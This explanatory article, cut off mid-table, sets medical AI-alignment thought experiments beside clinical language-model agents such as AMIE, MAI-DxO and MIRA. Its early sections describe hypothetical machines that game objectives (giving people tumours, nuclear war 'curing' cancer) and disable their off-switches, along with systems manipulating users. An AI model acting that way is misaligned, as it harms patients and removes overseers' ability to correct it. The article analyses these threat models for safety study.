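# Language-model clinical agents and the medical thought experiments of AI alignment

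## The medical thought experiments and what they assume

AI alignment research tries to get machines to pursue what people actually want. Many of its introductory arguments are thought experiments, and several of these are medical. Someone gives a powerful machine a plainly good medical aim, and the machine achieves it in a way that harms people. These stories fit older medical software badly, because a narrow clinical tool turns a fixed kind of input into a fixed kind of output, such as blood results into a risk score or an X-ray into a label, and then stops. Developers now also build clinical agents, which run on a language model, take several steps toward a medical task and choose each step based on the last. How far the thought experiments apply to these agents depends on what the stories assume.

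Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, uses cancer as his example, which the columnist Tanit Koch retells in The New World. Someone asks a machine to cure cancer as fast as it can, without mentioning the welfare of healthy people, and the machine gives everybody tumours so that it can run many trials side by side. Trials need people who have the disease, and finding them would otherwise take time.

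*Superintelligence FAQ*, by the essayist Scott Alexander (2016), imagines the same request made to a superintelligence, a mind far more intelligent than any human, with a worse outcome. The machine would have to choose among research strategies, such as one very likely to cure half of all cancers and one moderately likely to cure nine in ten. Its designers therefore have it balance how little cancer remains, how soon, and with what probability. Alexander argues that nuclear war scores better than medicine by these measures. Launching every missile would leave no cancer, work within hours and almost never fail, whereas drugs take years and may not work.

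Both are cases of specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not want. Alexander's machine exploits a gap in the definition of success, since dead people do not have cancer. Russell's machine does find a cure, and the harm comes from how it finds it. If the designers rewrote the goal as the number of living people cured, the missile plan would score zero, but the tumour plan would score better than before because it supplies more people to cure.

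### From a good aim to a harmful plan

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, states the argument in general terms. He writes that most AI research follows a "standard model" in which people define an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. He thinks a catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and people who cannot state their preferences completely and correctly.

In these thought experiments, people give a machine an objective because they do not know the steps for achieving it. Alexander points out that anyone who knew every step toward a cancer cure could simply carry them out. An objective short enough to write down omits things that people care about. The machine ranks courses of action by the objective alone, so an omitted good has a weight of zero, and a plan that gives up any amount of it for the smallest gain on the objective ranks higher. The more courses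 of action the machine can compare, the more likely it is that one of them makes such a trade. The harm follows if nobody inspects the plan before it takes effect and the machine can keep people from interrupting it.

Suppose ordinary trials would produce a cure in 20 years and the tumour plan would produce one in 2. An objective that scores only speed gives injuries a weight of zero, so it ranks the tumour plan 18 years ahead whether the plan injures ten people or ten million. Even a very small penalty, such as one minute of delay per injury, would reverse the ranking at ten million injuries, because it would add about 19 years to the tumour plan. Known harms are therefore fairly easy to include in the objective, but harms that nobody thought to list would still have a weight of zero.

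In a World Economic Forum podcast, Russell uses an example from outside medicine to show what happens when people try to list everything they care about. A machine told to reverse ocean acidification finds an efficient catalytic reaction that also consumes a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Its owners add oxygen to the objective, but the next reaction poisons the fish. They add the fish, and then they have to consider the seaweed. A person given the same job would come back and ask, because people often know that they don't know everything others care about.

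Russell notes that when a system recommends a treatment, the relevant preferences belong to patients, families, doctors, insurers, hospital systems and taxpayers, and nobody knows them all at the start of a case. Even two patients with the same tumour may want different things from the same drug.

### Agent, action space, horizon and objective

In AI research an agent is anything that perceives and acts, including very simple devices. Russell's example on the World Economic Forum podcast is a thermostat, which measures the temperature and switches a heater on or off by two rules. Almost any hospital monitor is an agent by that standard, but a clinical agent, as the term is used here, must also take several steps and adapt them. Its action space is the set of actions it may choose from at a given step, and its horizon is the number of steps it takes before a task ends. Its objective is the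 goal people instruct it to pursue or select its behaviour to achieve, which may differ from what patients need.

A tool that screens photographs of the retina for disease and answers yes or no has two possible outputs and one step, so a task can go in two ways. Another system might have ten actions, including asking a question, ordering a blood test and sending the patient home, and a horizon of five steps. If all ten actions remain open at each step, it has 10^5, or 100,000, possible sequences. Doubling the horizon to ten steps raises the figure to ten billion. In general, A actions over H steps give A^H sequences, so the horizon matters at least as much as the number of actions.

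The number of possible sequences is a poor measure of danger. Most of the 100,000 would be pointless, while one wrong "no" from the eye tool can cause a patient to lose their sight. But the number affects what people can check in advance. A clinic can think through the consequences of the eye tool's two answers before installing it. Nobody will read 100,000 sequences, so the clinic has to rely on rules about which actions are available, tests of a sample, or a clinician who reviews each action as it arises.

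The objective can also cover several steps. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding some results more than others, and its usual objective is the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where r is the reward at each step. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, while near 1 a loss now is acceptable for a larger gain later. Russell's cancer example needs a value near 1, because giving people tumours increases the amount of cancer at first and reduces it only after the trials produce results.

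### The six assumptions

Russell's two conditions, a competent machine and an imperfect objective, hide several others. Taken apart, the cancer stories presuppose six things.

1. A flawed objective. The stated goal leaves out something that patients or other people need, or gives it the wrong weight. In Russell's version the omission is the welfare of the healthy. The designers in these stories are neither malicious nor unusually careless, and the argument depends on that: it concerns the limits of what anyone can write down. As Quanta Magazine reports his view, nobody can include and correctly weigh every goal, subgoal, exception and caveat, or even know what the right ones are.

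2. Planning. The machine chooses actions for their later consequences. Chess programs do this by looking ahead, comparing where each possible move would lead. Many useful machines do nothing of the kind. Conn (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, contrasts goal-seeking robots with the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that merely executes a procedure its designers expect to work. If a kitten has left a mess on the carpet, the Roomba spreads it around the room. That is a failure, but no search for a cleverer way to clean lies behind it.

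3. A wide action space. Among the actions open to the machine are some that its designers never considered for the task. A cancer researcher's ordinary actions include ordering reagents and analysing scans. The machines in the stories can also reach the bodies of healthy people, or missile silos.

4. Great capability. The machine can find the harmful plan and carry it out. Alexander is explicit that this matters: an AI with roughly human abilities, asked to cure cancer, would have no better options than a human has, such as becoming a doctor or going into drug research. Its objective could be just as defective as the superintelligent machine's, and for the time being nobody would notice.

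5. Action without prior review. Under prior review a clinician checks an action before it takes effect; under retrospective review the check comes only afterwards. A research ethics committee would throw out the tumour plan at the first reading, and so the story needs a machine that never submits it. Prior review has its own limit, which Alexander illustrates with a superintelligence in an airtight chamber that hands out a cancer drug. People then manufacture the drug and inject it into millions, on the strength of a review by people who may not understand how it works.

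6. Resistance to correction. The machine keeps people from switching it off or changing its goal. No hatred or fear of death is necessary for this. A machine that is off cures no cancer, so a plan that protects the machine scores higher than one that leaves the switch within reach.

The third and fourth assumptions are easy to confuse. In an interview with the Carnegie Council (2020), Russell remarked that chess programs never think of bribing the referee because they are too stupid. That is true, but a chess program is also limited to outputting moves, so no amount of skill at choosing them would let it bribe anyone. High capability can coexist with a narrow action space, and in medicine it often does. A system may know a great deal of pharmacology but have no means of ordering a drug. Capability and action space are not fully separate, though, because a capable enough system that can talk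 to people might persuade them to act for it.

Some versions need little capability, as a milder medical example shows. Iyad Rahwan, who heads the Center for Humans and Machines in Berlin, described to Prospect a machine instructed to sell more IVF, the fertility treatment. It might learn to encourage people to put off having children, because some of them would then need IVF later. The machine would act only by sending messages, and it would need roughly the skill of an advertising system that can track results over years. The example depends mainly on the flawed objective, the planning and the absence of review.

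Russell and his Berkeley colleagues formalized the sixth assumption in the off-switch game. Quanta Magazine explains it with a robot that must decide whether to book an expensive hotel room for a woman named Harriet. The robot estimates that the room is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with an average of +10. Doing nothing is worth 0. The robot can book at once, or it can ask Harriet and let her refuse. If every value in the range is equally likely, asking is worth +18 on average, because Harriet refuses whenever the room's value to her is negative, and the result is then 0 instead of a loss. Uncertainty therefore gives the robot a reason to leave her in control. If the robot were certain that the value was +10, it would gain nothing by asking. In Conn's version, a robot with a fixed objective goes ahead with its plan and disables the switch. The machines in the cancer stories also have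 fixed objectives.

People can get hurt even when fewer than six of the assumptions hold. Russell's favourite present-day case is the software that picks what social media users see next. On the World Economic Forum podcast, he describes it as a policy that learns to maximise clicks over the long term and represents a person only as a history of clicks. Its action space is small (choose the next item), and it has no concept of human beings. Yet in his group's mathematical models, such a policy learns to change people so that they become more predictable and click more. He concedes that the companies hold the data that would show whether this has happened on a large scale, and he calls the outside evidence suggestive. If he is right, a long horizon and the lack of review can partly make up for modest capability. The extreme outcomes in the cancer stories still require all six assumptions,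 or nearly all.

### A narrow tool against the list

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction of the body to infection, can kill within hours. A typical sepsis alarm calculates a patient's risk from vital signs and laboratory results and alerts staff when the risk passes a threshold. Russell has done related research. *Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (Nemani, 2015) lists intensive-care monitoring among his research topics at the University of California, San Francisco.

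Such an alarm lacks most of the properties on the list. It does not plan, because it calculates the same function of the same inputs every time, regardless of what the alert will cause. Its only possible actions are to alert or stay silent. It may be very capable on one question, but it cannot answer any others. It cannot treat anyone, so a nurse or doctor has to act on an alert before the patient gets an antibiotic. Nobody reviews the cases where it stays silent, however, so a patient it misses may get no second look. It also does not resist correction. The hospital can raise the threshold or switch the alarm off, and the software neither represents that possibility nor counters it. A hospital may be slow to retire a bad alarm for reasons of money or habit, and Russell describes a similar problem in social media, where revenue protects the algorithms from change, but in both cases the resistance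 comes from people.

The first assumption remains, and a narrow tool can satisfy it completely. Russell uses image recognition as an example. Developers usually train a classifier to make the fewest mistakes on a set of labelled photographs, which treats all mistakes as equal. Confusing two breeds of terrier is trivial, but when Google's system labelled a human being as a gorilla, people were deeply upset, and Russell told the Carnegie Council that it was a very expensive mistake. With about 20,000 visual categories, any of which a system could mistake for any other, there are some 400 million kinds of error. Some are worse than others, and nobody has ever written down how bad each one is.

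The eye-screening tool can make only two kinds of error, a missed disease and a false alarm, but its developers can still get the objective wrong. Suppose 50 people in 1,000 have the disease. A tool that classifies everyone as disease-free makes 50 mistakes. A second tool finds 45 of the 50 cases but raises 100 false alarms, so it makes 105 mistakes. A developer who wants the fewest mistakes will pick the first tool, which is right 95 per cent of the time but useless because it never detects the disease. If a missed disease counts as much as 20 false alarms, the first tool scores 1,000 penalty points and the second only 200. Any weight above about 2.2 favours the second tool.

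Narrowing a tool removes the planning, the wide action space and the resistance. A badly chosen target remains, though it becomes easier to correct. A clinic that screens for one disease only has to agree on how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm, and it can find out fairly quickly what the tool gets wrong. Narrowness also limits the harm to one type, though the total can be large if the same mistake repeats across every patient.

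### Clinical agents and the models they run on

Clinical agents fall into three kinds. Diagnostic dialogue systems interview a patient, choose each question based on earlier answers, and propose a diagnosis or a next step. Record agents work inside the electronic health record (EHR), the system that hospital or clinic staff use to store patient data and order tests, drugs and procedures. Triage and prescribing systems decide how urgently a patient needs care and who should provide it, or handle prescriptions.

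Clinical agents are built on a general-purpose language model, which developers train on broad text and which people can use for many tasks. Such a model is general in the subjects it covers. It can discuss kidney failure, contract law and baking, so it brings knowledge to a task that a sepsis alarm lacks, though it may not act on that knowledge. Russell uses "general-purpose AI" differently, to mean systems that could quickly learn to perform well in any task environment where humans can.

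On its own, a language model takes in text, produces text and stops. To turn it into an agent, developers have to wrap it in software that feeds each result back so the model can take another step, connects it to tools such as a record search or an order form, stores what has happened so far, and determines when the task is over. The same model might summarise a discharge letter when a doctor clicks a button, which takes one step and outputs only text. With a loop and a limit of twenty questions, it could interview a patient. With permission to write to the record, it could also order the tests. The model's medical knowledge is the same in all three systems, but the action space and horizon differ greatly.

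"Open-ended" describes the goal as well as the range of possible actions. Alexander distinguishes a closed-ended goal, such as finding the first hundred digits of pi, from an open-ended one, such as finding as many digits as possible within a year. Only the second gives a machine a reason to seize more computers. Most clinical tasks are closed-ended. For example, the task of booking a follow-up appointment for one patient ends when the appointment exists. An instruction to keep a whole clinic's blood-pressure figures as low as possible never ends, and it could reward odd behaviour, such as steering the patients with the highest readings to another clinic. A language model can receive either instruction, though what it pursues depends on its training as well as the wording.

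It is more useful to measure what an agent's actions can alter in the world, and how easily someone can undo them, than to count its possible outputs. By the arithmetic above, a dialogue system that can produce any sentence has an astronomically larger action space than a record agent with ten buttons. But its sentences change only what a patient or doctor believes, while one of the ten buttons may start a drug. Talk is not necessarily harmless, though. In Rahwan's IVF example, persuasion was the machine's only tool.

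Of the six assumptions, much of the capability and some ability to write out a plan come with the model. The action space, the horizon and whether actions are reviewed first depend on the people who deploy it. The cancer stories need a system that has a wide action space and also acts without prior review, but a developer can grant either one without the other.

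## How diagnostic dialogue systems choose questions and decide when to stop

At each step of an interview, a diagnostic dialogue system can ask another question, suggest a test, or stop and name the likely diagnoses. One such system is Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), a research system that Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues presented in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Nature, 2025). Google has since rebuilt AMIE several times on newer language models, so a result for one version may not hold for another.

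### A consultation with AMIE

Saab, Freyberg and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning*, describe a version that can read photographs, heart tracings and documents as well as text. Suppose a woman writes to it that she has had a red rash on her arm for a week. This example is invented, but the steps below follow the paper's description.

The software first updates a patient profile, a structured record of her main complaint, age and sex, the symptoms she has and does not have, her medical, family and travel history, and her medicines. The profile also lists the information the system still needs, in order of priority. After one message, that list covers almost everything.

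After a few exchanges, the model starts to draft a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. The patient does not see this draft. If she describes the rash as ring-shaped, the list might include ringworm, which is a fungal infection, and Lyme disease, which people catch from ticks.

The software then makes a separate call to the language model to decide whether to continue. Given the conversation and the draft list, the model judges whether there is enough information for a reasonable differential diagnosis. If there isn't, it writes a question about a gap in the profile or about something that would distinguish between the conditions on the list. It might ask for a photo of the rash, and for another in better light if the first is unclear, or ask whether she has been walking in long grass, because a yes would make Lyme disease more likely and hardly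 change the likelihood of ringworm. Her answer goes into the profile, the model revises the list, and the software repeats the decision.

Once the model determines that it has enough information, the software moves from history-taking to diagnosis and management. AMIE asks a few more questions to support or rule out the conditions on its list of possible diagnoses, and another call to the model determines when the list is ready. The patient then sees five to ten conditions in order of likelihood, with the evidence for each, and a plan that may include tests or treatment. In the final phase, AMIE answers the patient's questions until she has no more, then writes a summary for a clinician.

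The system has no preset number of questions and stops when the model judges that it has enough information. Saab and colleagues considered putting the whole process into one long prompt, but they expected separate phases and an explicit record to give more control over the conversation.

In a test of AMIE, 25 actors played patients in 105 scenarios and chatted with either the system or a primary care physician, without knowing which. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 29 of 32 general measures, including diagnostic accuracy. But the physicians had to use text chat, which is not how most of them normally see patients. In *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*, Palepu (2026) announced a version that holds consultations by live video, again in simulated settings.

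### The management agent

After a diagnosis, a doctor has to choose a treatment, check whether it works and change it if it does not. Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025) added a second agent to AMIE for these tasks in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*. Nature published the work in June 2026. Its press release, carried by Nature Asia (2026), also lists a paper on MIRA, an agent that acts inside a health record.

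The dialogue agent talks to the patient and replies within seconds. For each reply, it plans what to do next, drafts a message and revises the draft. The management agent can take up to a minute. It writes up to five search queries, uses them to pick about six documents from a collection of 627 clinical guidelines, and drafts four plans. It then merges the drafts into one plan that cites guidelines for its recommendations. Both agents share a patient record that is kept between visits.

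The plan also influences what AMIE asks, because the dialogue agent reads the latest version before it replies. Google's researchers acknowledge in the *Peer Review File* (2026) that this version can be a few turns out of date, but they found that the plan stays the same on most turns. The system also computes a final plan from the whole conversation.

Palepu and colleagues compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians from India and Canada in 100 scenarios of three visits each. The same actor played each scenario once with AMIE and once with a physician, in random order. Specialist physicians, who did not know which plans were AMIE's, then graded the plans on 15 measures. AMIE was not significantly worse on any of them. At the first visit, the specialists judged 88 per cent of AMIE's plans appropriate overall, against 74 per cent of the physicians' plans. They found AMIE's treatment recommendations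 precise enough in 94 per cent of cases, against 67 per cent for the physicians. At the follow-up visits, the physicians avoided unnecessary investigations slightly more often, but the difference could have been due to chance.

A separate test used 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines. AMIE did better than the physicians on the harder questions. On the easier ones, with reference material available, it answered 73.8 per cent correctly and the physicians 67.4 per cent. A referee pointed out that Google had used the same base model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to draft the questions and to build AMIE, which might have favoured AMIE.

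The referees also questioned the comparison with physicians. One who read the physicians' conversations found that in a rheumatoid arthritis case the doctor jumped to the diagnosis without asking anything further. If the physicians performed unusually badly in these chats, AMIE's lead over them is weak evidence about ordinary care. Another referee noted that the guidelines were British but the physicians practised in India and Canada, and that nobody had tested the system with individual parts removed. The good results may therefore come from the management agent or simply from a better language model. The published version, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026), still calls for further research before anyone uses AMIE in real care.

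One referee who tried AMIE complained that, like a medical student, it asked many questions but few discerning ones. Palepu and colleagues had graded the plans and the conversations, but had not assessed whether each question was worth asking.

### What another question is worth

Decision theory has a measure for this, the value of information. A question or test is valuable if its result might lead to a better decision. If L(a) is the loss from taking action a, and r is the result of the test, then:

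value of information = min E[L(a)] − E[min E[L(a) | r]]

The first term is the expected loss of the best action available now. The second is the expected loss if one picks the best action after seeing the result, averaged over all possible results. The rule is to ask or test only while this value is greater than the cost.

Suppose a patient has a cough and a fever, the chance of pneumonia is 20 per cent, and the doctor must decide whether to prescribe an antibiotic. Untreated pneumonia counts as a loss of 100 points, and an unnecessary antibiotic as a loss of 10. The expected loss is 0.8 × 10 = 8 points from prescribing now and 0.2 × 100 = 20 points from not prescribing, so without more information the doctor should prescribe.

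A chest X-ray carries a penalty of 3 points for money, time and radiation, and it is right nine times out of ten, whether or not the patient has pneumonia. Of 1,000 such patients, 200 have pneumonia. The X-ray detects 180 of them and misses 20, and it gives false alarms for 80 of the 800 who do not have it. If the doctor treats only the patients with a positive result, the false alarms add 800 penalty points and the missed cases add 2,000. That averages 2.8 points per patient, compared with 8 without the X-ray. The X-ray therefore saves 5.2 points per patient, which is more than its 3-point penalty, so the doctor should order it.

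If the X-ray is positive, the chance of pneumonia rises to about 69 per cent. A second, independent test of the same accuracy would provide more information, but it would be worth nothing because it couldn't change the decision. Even a negative result would only cancel out the first and return the chance to 20 per cent, at which the doctor should still prescribe. If the X-ray is negative, the chance of pneumonia falls below 3 per cent, and a second test would be worth about 1.5 points, which is less than its cost. Either way, the doctor should stop after one X-ray.

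The answer depends heavily on the losses. If untreated pneumonia counted as a loss of 1,000 points, even the first X-ray would be worthless, because the doctor should prescribe regardless of the result. The calculation also covers only the next step. Sometimes two tests are worth doing together although neither is worth doing alone, and a system has to plan several steps ahead to detect this.

Several recent systems have explicit stopping rules, but most of these rules use probabilities and leave out the losses. In *MoBayes* (2026), a separate statistical module chooses the question that should reduce uncertainty the most, and the language model only words the question and interprets the answer. The module gives a diagnosis once the probability of one disease passes a set threshold, or gives none if it reaches the turn limit first. The system in *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating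 patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) stops when one diagnosis exceeds 95 per cent, when no remaining question would provide information, or after five questions.

In the pneumonia example, a 95 per cent threshold would have kept the system testing at 69 per cent certainty, even though the next test could not change the treatment. A threshold can also stop a system too early, because 95 per cent certainty that a headache is harmless may be too low if the remaining 5 per cent is the chance of a brain haemorrhage.

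*Safe to Stop?* (2026) instead proposes a separate layer that estimates how likely the agent's current diagnosis is to be wrong, then accepts the diagnosis, lets the agent continue, or defers. The paper sets the limits for these decisions using statistical tests on known cases, so that it can guarantee a bound on the risk.

AMIE decides whether to continue by having a language model judge whether the information is sufficient, rather than by using such a formula. Language models often answer when they should not. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) removed the correct option from 500 multiple-choice medical questions and gave them to five leading models. The models still picked a wrong option in 55 to 81 per cent of cases. On 861 open-ended health questions, they gave an inappropriate answer 30 per cent of the time on average. Instructions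 that stressed safety reduced the problem but did not remove it. These tests did not involve long interviews, where models may also abandon a correct early assessment when someone later suggests something else, according to research reviewed in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026).

Simply making a model ask more questions is a poor remedy. In *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026), a test based on conversations about stroke, models that asked more questions in non-emergency cases tended to score higher on history-taking, but some asked several questions and still scored badly. The test limits the number of questions because a benchmark without a limit can reward length itself. A developer who selected models by a benchmark without a limit would invite specification gaming, and patients would sit through longer interviews that did not lead to better diagnoses.

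### Putting a price on tests

Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) factors the cost of tests into its decisions. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduced it along with a benchmark built from 304 difficult cases in the New England Journal of Medicine. The system starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis.

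A second language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when the system asks for it. If the system orders a test that the published case does not mention, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result. In early trials, it instead replied that the result was not available, which showed the system which tests were irrelevant to the diagnosis. Each visit costs $300, however many questions it includes, and test prices come from a large American health system.

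MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses with their probabilities, and another picks up to three tests that would best tell them apart. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and a fifth checks the work for errors. The panel then agrees on the next action. In one setting, the panel sees the estimated price of an order before placing it and can cancel the order.

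In one case, a patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected a reaction to antibiotics and ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests. It spent $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong. With MAI-DxO, the same model considered poisons available in a hospital, asked about hand sanitizer, and confirmed the answer with a blood test, for a total of $795. The question had a high value of information because it cost almost nothing and changed which test to order.

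The main results were:

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, low-cost setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The low-cost setting was about as accurate as o3 alone at less than a third of the cost. Combining several panels raised accuracy by 5.6 percentage points but added $4,788 per case, or roughly $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. Whether that is worth paying depends on the disease. MAI-DxO has prices for tests but no measure of the harm of a wrong diagnosis, so it cannot make that judgment and instead commits to a diagnosis when its certainty passes a threshold.

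The comparison with physicians is much weaker than it looks from the figures. The 21 physicians were generalists, and Nori and colleagues did not let them use search engines, colleagues or textbooks. The physicians saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the figures for the AI systems cover all 304. The benchmark also contains no healthy patients, so it cannot measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in someone who has none. The models are from 2025. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Pushes Toward ‘Medical Superintelligence’ in Healthcare* reported that the results were still under peer review in March 2026.

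### AMIE with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred adults completed a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and 98 of them then attended the appointment with a doctor or nurse practitioner. Schaekermann announced the study's peer-reviewed version on 8 October 2026 in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

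This AMIE had less freedom than the versions tested in simulations. It could not see photographs or the patient's health record. It presented possible diagnoses to the patient as topics to discuss with the doctor, and could suggest next steps the same way. It also wrote a full management plan, which the researchers used only for evaluation and did not show to patients or doctors. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints.

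A supervising physician watched every conversation live through a shared screen. The supervisor was to stop the conversation if they had an immediate concern that someone would come to harm, saw a potential for clinical harm, saw that the patient was seriously distressed by the conversation, or were asked by the patient to stop. No supervisor stopped a conversation. After each conversation, the supervisor spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

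The supervisors did make some corrections. Brodeur and colleagues describe three remarks to patients, including one about a past operation that AMIE had placed in the future. For the Lancet version, TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports one hallucination (a false statement by the model) and clinical clarifications in five cases. According to Libnanews' *AMIE*, one treating clinician rated a conversation as somewhat harmful because it listed lymphoma, a cancer, as a possibility, which might have made the patient anxious.

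Eight weeks after the appointments, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output reviewed the patients' charts and determined the final diagnosis. It was AMIE's first choice in 56 per cent of cases, among its first three in 75 per cent, and among its first seven in 90 per cent. Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the treating clinicians, without knowing whose they were. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans significantly more practical and more cost-effective.

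*Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) attributes this to context. The clinicians could examine the patient, read the record and draw on their knowledge of the clinic. That is probably part of the reason. A system that cannot listen to a patient's chest has more possibilities left to rule out, so it may recommend tests that an examination would make unnecessary.

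Brodeur and colleagues also looked at the probabilities AMIE assigned to its diagnoses during the conversations. Further questions helped only in the conversations where AMIE was right, and in those it had usually been on the right track from the first exchange. But its confidence rose as the conversation went on whether or not it was approaching the right diagnosis, so a rule that stops at a set level of confidence would not reliably catch the wrong ones.

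Every patient in this single-arm study used AMIE, so without a comparison group it cannot show that patients who talk to AMIE get better care, recover sooner or need less of a doctor's time than those who do not. Clinicians returned questionnaires for only 60 of the 98 visits. In 44 of those questionnaires, the clinician had read the AMIE material beforehand, and 33 of the 44 described it as helpful. That opinion is favourable, but the clinicians knew they were using something new.

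The sample is also too small to rule out rare harms. If a serious problem occurred in 3 per cent of conversations, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 100. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 conversations without an incident. Even then, the result would apply only to conversations under live supervision, with patients who knew that a doctor was watching. None of the patients needed emergency care, so the study could not test whether AMIE would recognise an emergency, as public chatbots that advise on urgency must.

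The accuracy figures have another weakness. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis. Many of the treating clinicians had read AMIE's list before the appointment, and in 25 of the 44 questionnaires they said it had probably or definitely changed what they did. Some clinicians may have chosen a diagnosis partly because AMIE had suggested it. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower, though still high, for the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test confirmed.

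### Which assumptions dialogue meets

Diagnostic dialogue systems meet the thought experiments' assumption that an AI plans, at least over short horizons. AMIE chooses questions based on what the answers will allow it to conclude, and the management agent extends this planning over several visits. AMIE mostly plans what to find out, whereas the machines in the cancer thought experiments plan changes to the world over years.

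The objective can also be flawed. MAI-DxO uses a test's price to represent everything unpleasant about it, so the system has a reason to choose a painful procedure over a painless one if the painful one is cheaper. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a practical system would have to consider discomfort, risk and waiting times. Leaving these out would probably lead to a badly chosen test, which is bad for the patient but much less dramatic than the outcomes in the thought experiments.

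AMIE can write a wide range of messages, but they have a medical effect only if a patient or doctor acts on them. A doctor may catch a mistaken recommendation, but may not get the chance if the patient reads it first, feels reassured and cancels an appointment.

At Beth Israel, patients read AMIE's messages as it wrote them. The supervisor could interrupt but did not approve each message first, so only the treatment, which a clinician decided on later, had prior review in the strict sense. These systems have substantial diagnostic ability, though the evidence comes mostly from simulations. Their designs do not include resistance to correction. The supervisor could end a conversation at any time, and AMIE could not prevent this.

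The versions of AMIE that propose treatment over several visits, or examine patients by video, have so far been tested only with actors. When AMIE spoke with real patients, the researchers withheld the management plan, limited AMIE to text and put a physician on the call.

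## How agents act inside a health record

Unlike AMIE, which can only give advice, a record agent can place an order itself. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action). This agent interviews a patient in the emergency department, orders and reads tests, prescribes drugs, schedules operations and admits the patient to hospital.

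MIRA has done this only in a sandbox, a simulated record cut off from live care. The cases come from MIMIC-IV, a research database of patients treated between 2008 and 2019 at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the Boston hospital that later tested AMIE. OpenAI's GPT-4o talks to the patient and uses the tools, while a second OpenAI model, o1-preview, writes the plans. Another language model plays the patient. GPT-4o and o1-preview date from 2024, so an agent built on newer models might do better.

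### An appendicitis case from start to finish

A case begins with one line that gives the patient's main complaint, such as abdominal pain. MIRA then interviews the patient by chat. It is instructed to start with open questions and ask no more than two at a time. The model that plays the patient works from a summary of what the real patient told the doctors. It must use everyday language, deny any symptom not in the summary, and withhold anything the hospital discovered later. In appendicitis cases, the patient often describes the typical pattern of pain that starts around the navel and moves to the lower right of the abdomen.

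Once it has the history, MIRA calls its Plan tool, which sends the conversation so far to o1-preview. The model returns a list of next steps with conditions, such as using a CT scan if ultrasound is unavailable. MIRA then requests a physical examination, and the software looks up what a doctor in Boston found at the time. Next, MIRA requests blood tests, then imaging. If the results indicate appendicitis, it starts medication, searches a catalogue for the right operation, requests it and adjusts the drugs the patient will need around the time of surgery. Finally, it calls the Admission tool, which records a diagnosis and closes the case.

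Each order has to reach the record in a form that hospital software can process, so MIRA uses FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard for reading and writing health-record data that represents every patient, order and result as a set of fixed fields. To order a CT scan of the abdomen, the language model selects the RadiologyRequest tool and fills in the type of scan, the body region and a note for the radiologist. MIRA's software looks up the standard medical codes for that scan, adds the patient, the date and MIRA's own identity as the requesting practitioner, and sends the request to the server. The server returns the radiologist's report from the real patient's file. The software adds the report to the conversation, and the model reads it before choosing the next step.

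A drug order needs more fields. A patient might need 1 g of the antibiotic ceftriaxone into a vein every 24 hours. MIRA has to enter the dose (1), its unit (g), the period (24), its unit (h), the frequency (1) and the route (intravenous) separately. One wrong field can change the treatment even if the written instruction beside it is correct.

The software uses token masking for many fields. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, picking each from a list of candidates. Masking removes every candidate that could not lead to a valid entry. MIRA therefore cannot order a blood test that does not exist, although it can still order the wrong one. Masking gives much less protection for drug names and doses because those fields are open.

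### What 85,000 options amount to

Ferber and colleagues write that MIRA has 11 tools and more than 85,000 options. The supplement to Kather's *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents*, named here after the professor in Dresden who is the paper's corresponding author, gives the number for each tool:

| Tool | What MIRA can do with it |
|---|---|
| PatientHistory | Read documents from earlier visits (pancreatic cancer cases only) |
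| PhysicalExaminationRequest | Retrieve the examination findings |
| LabRequest | Order any of 246 blood and other laboratory tests |
| UrineRequest | Order any of 28 urine tests |
| MicrobiologyRequest | Order any of 176 tests for infections |
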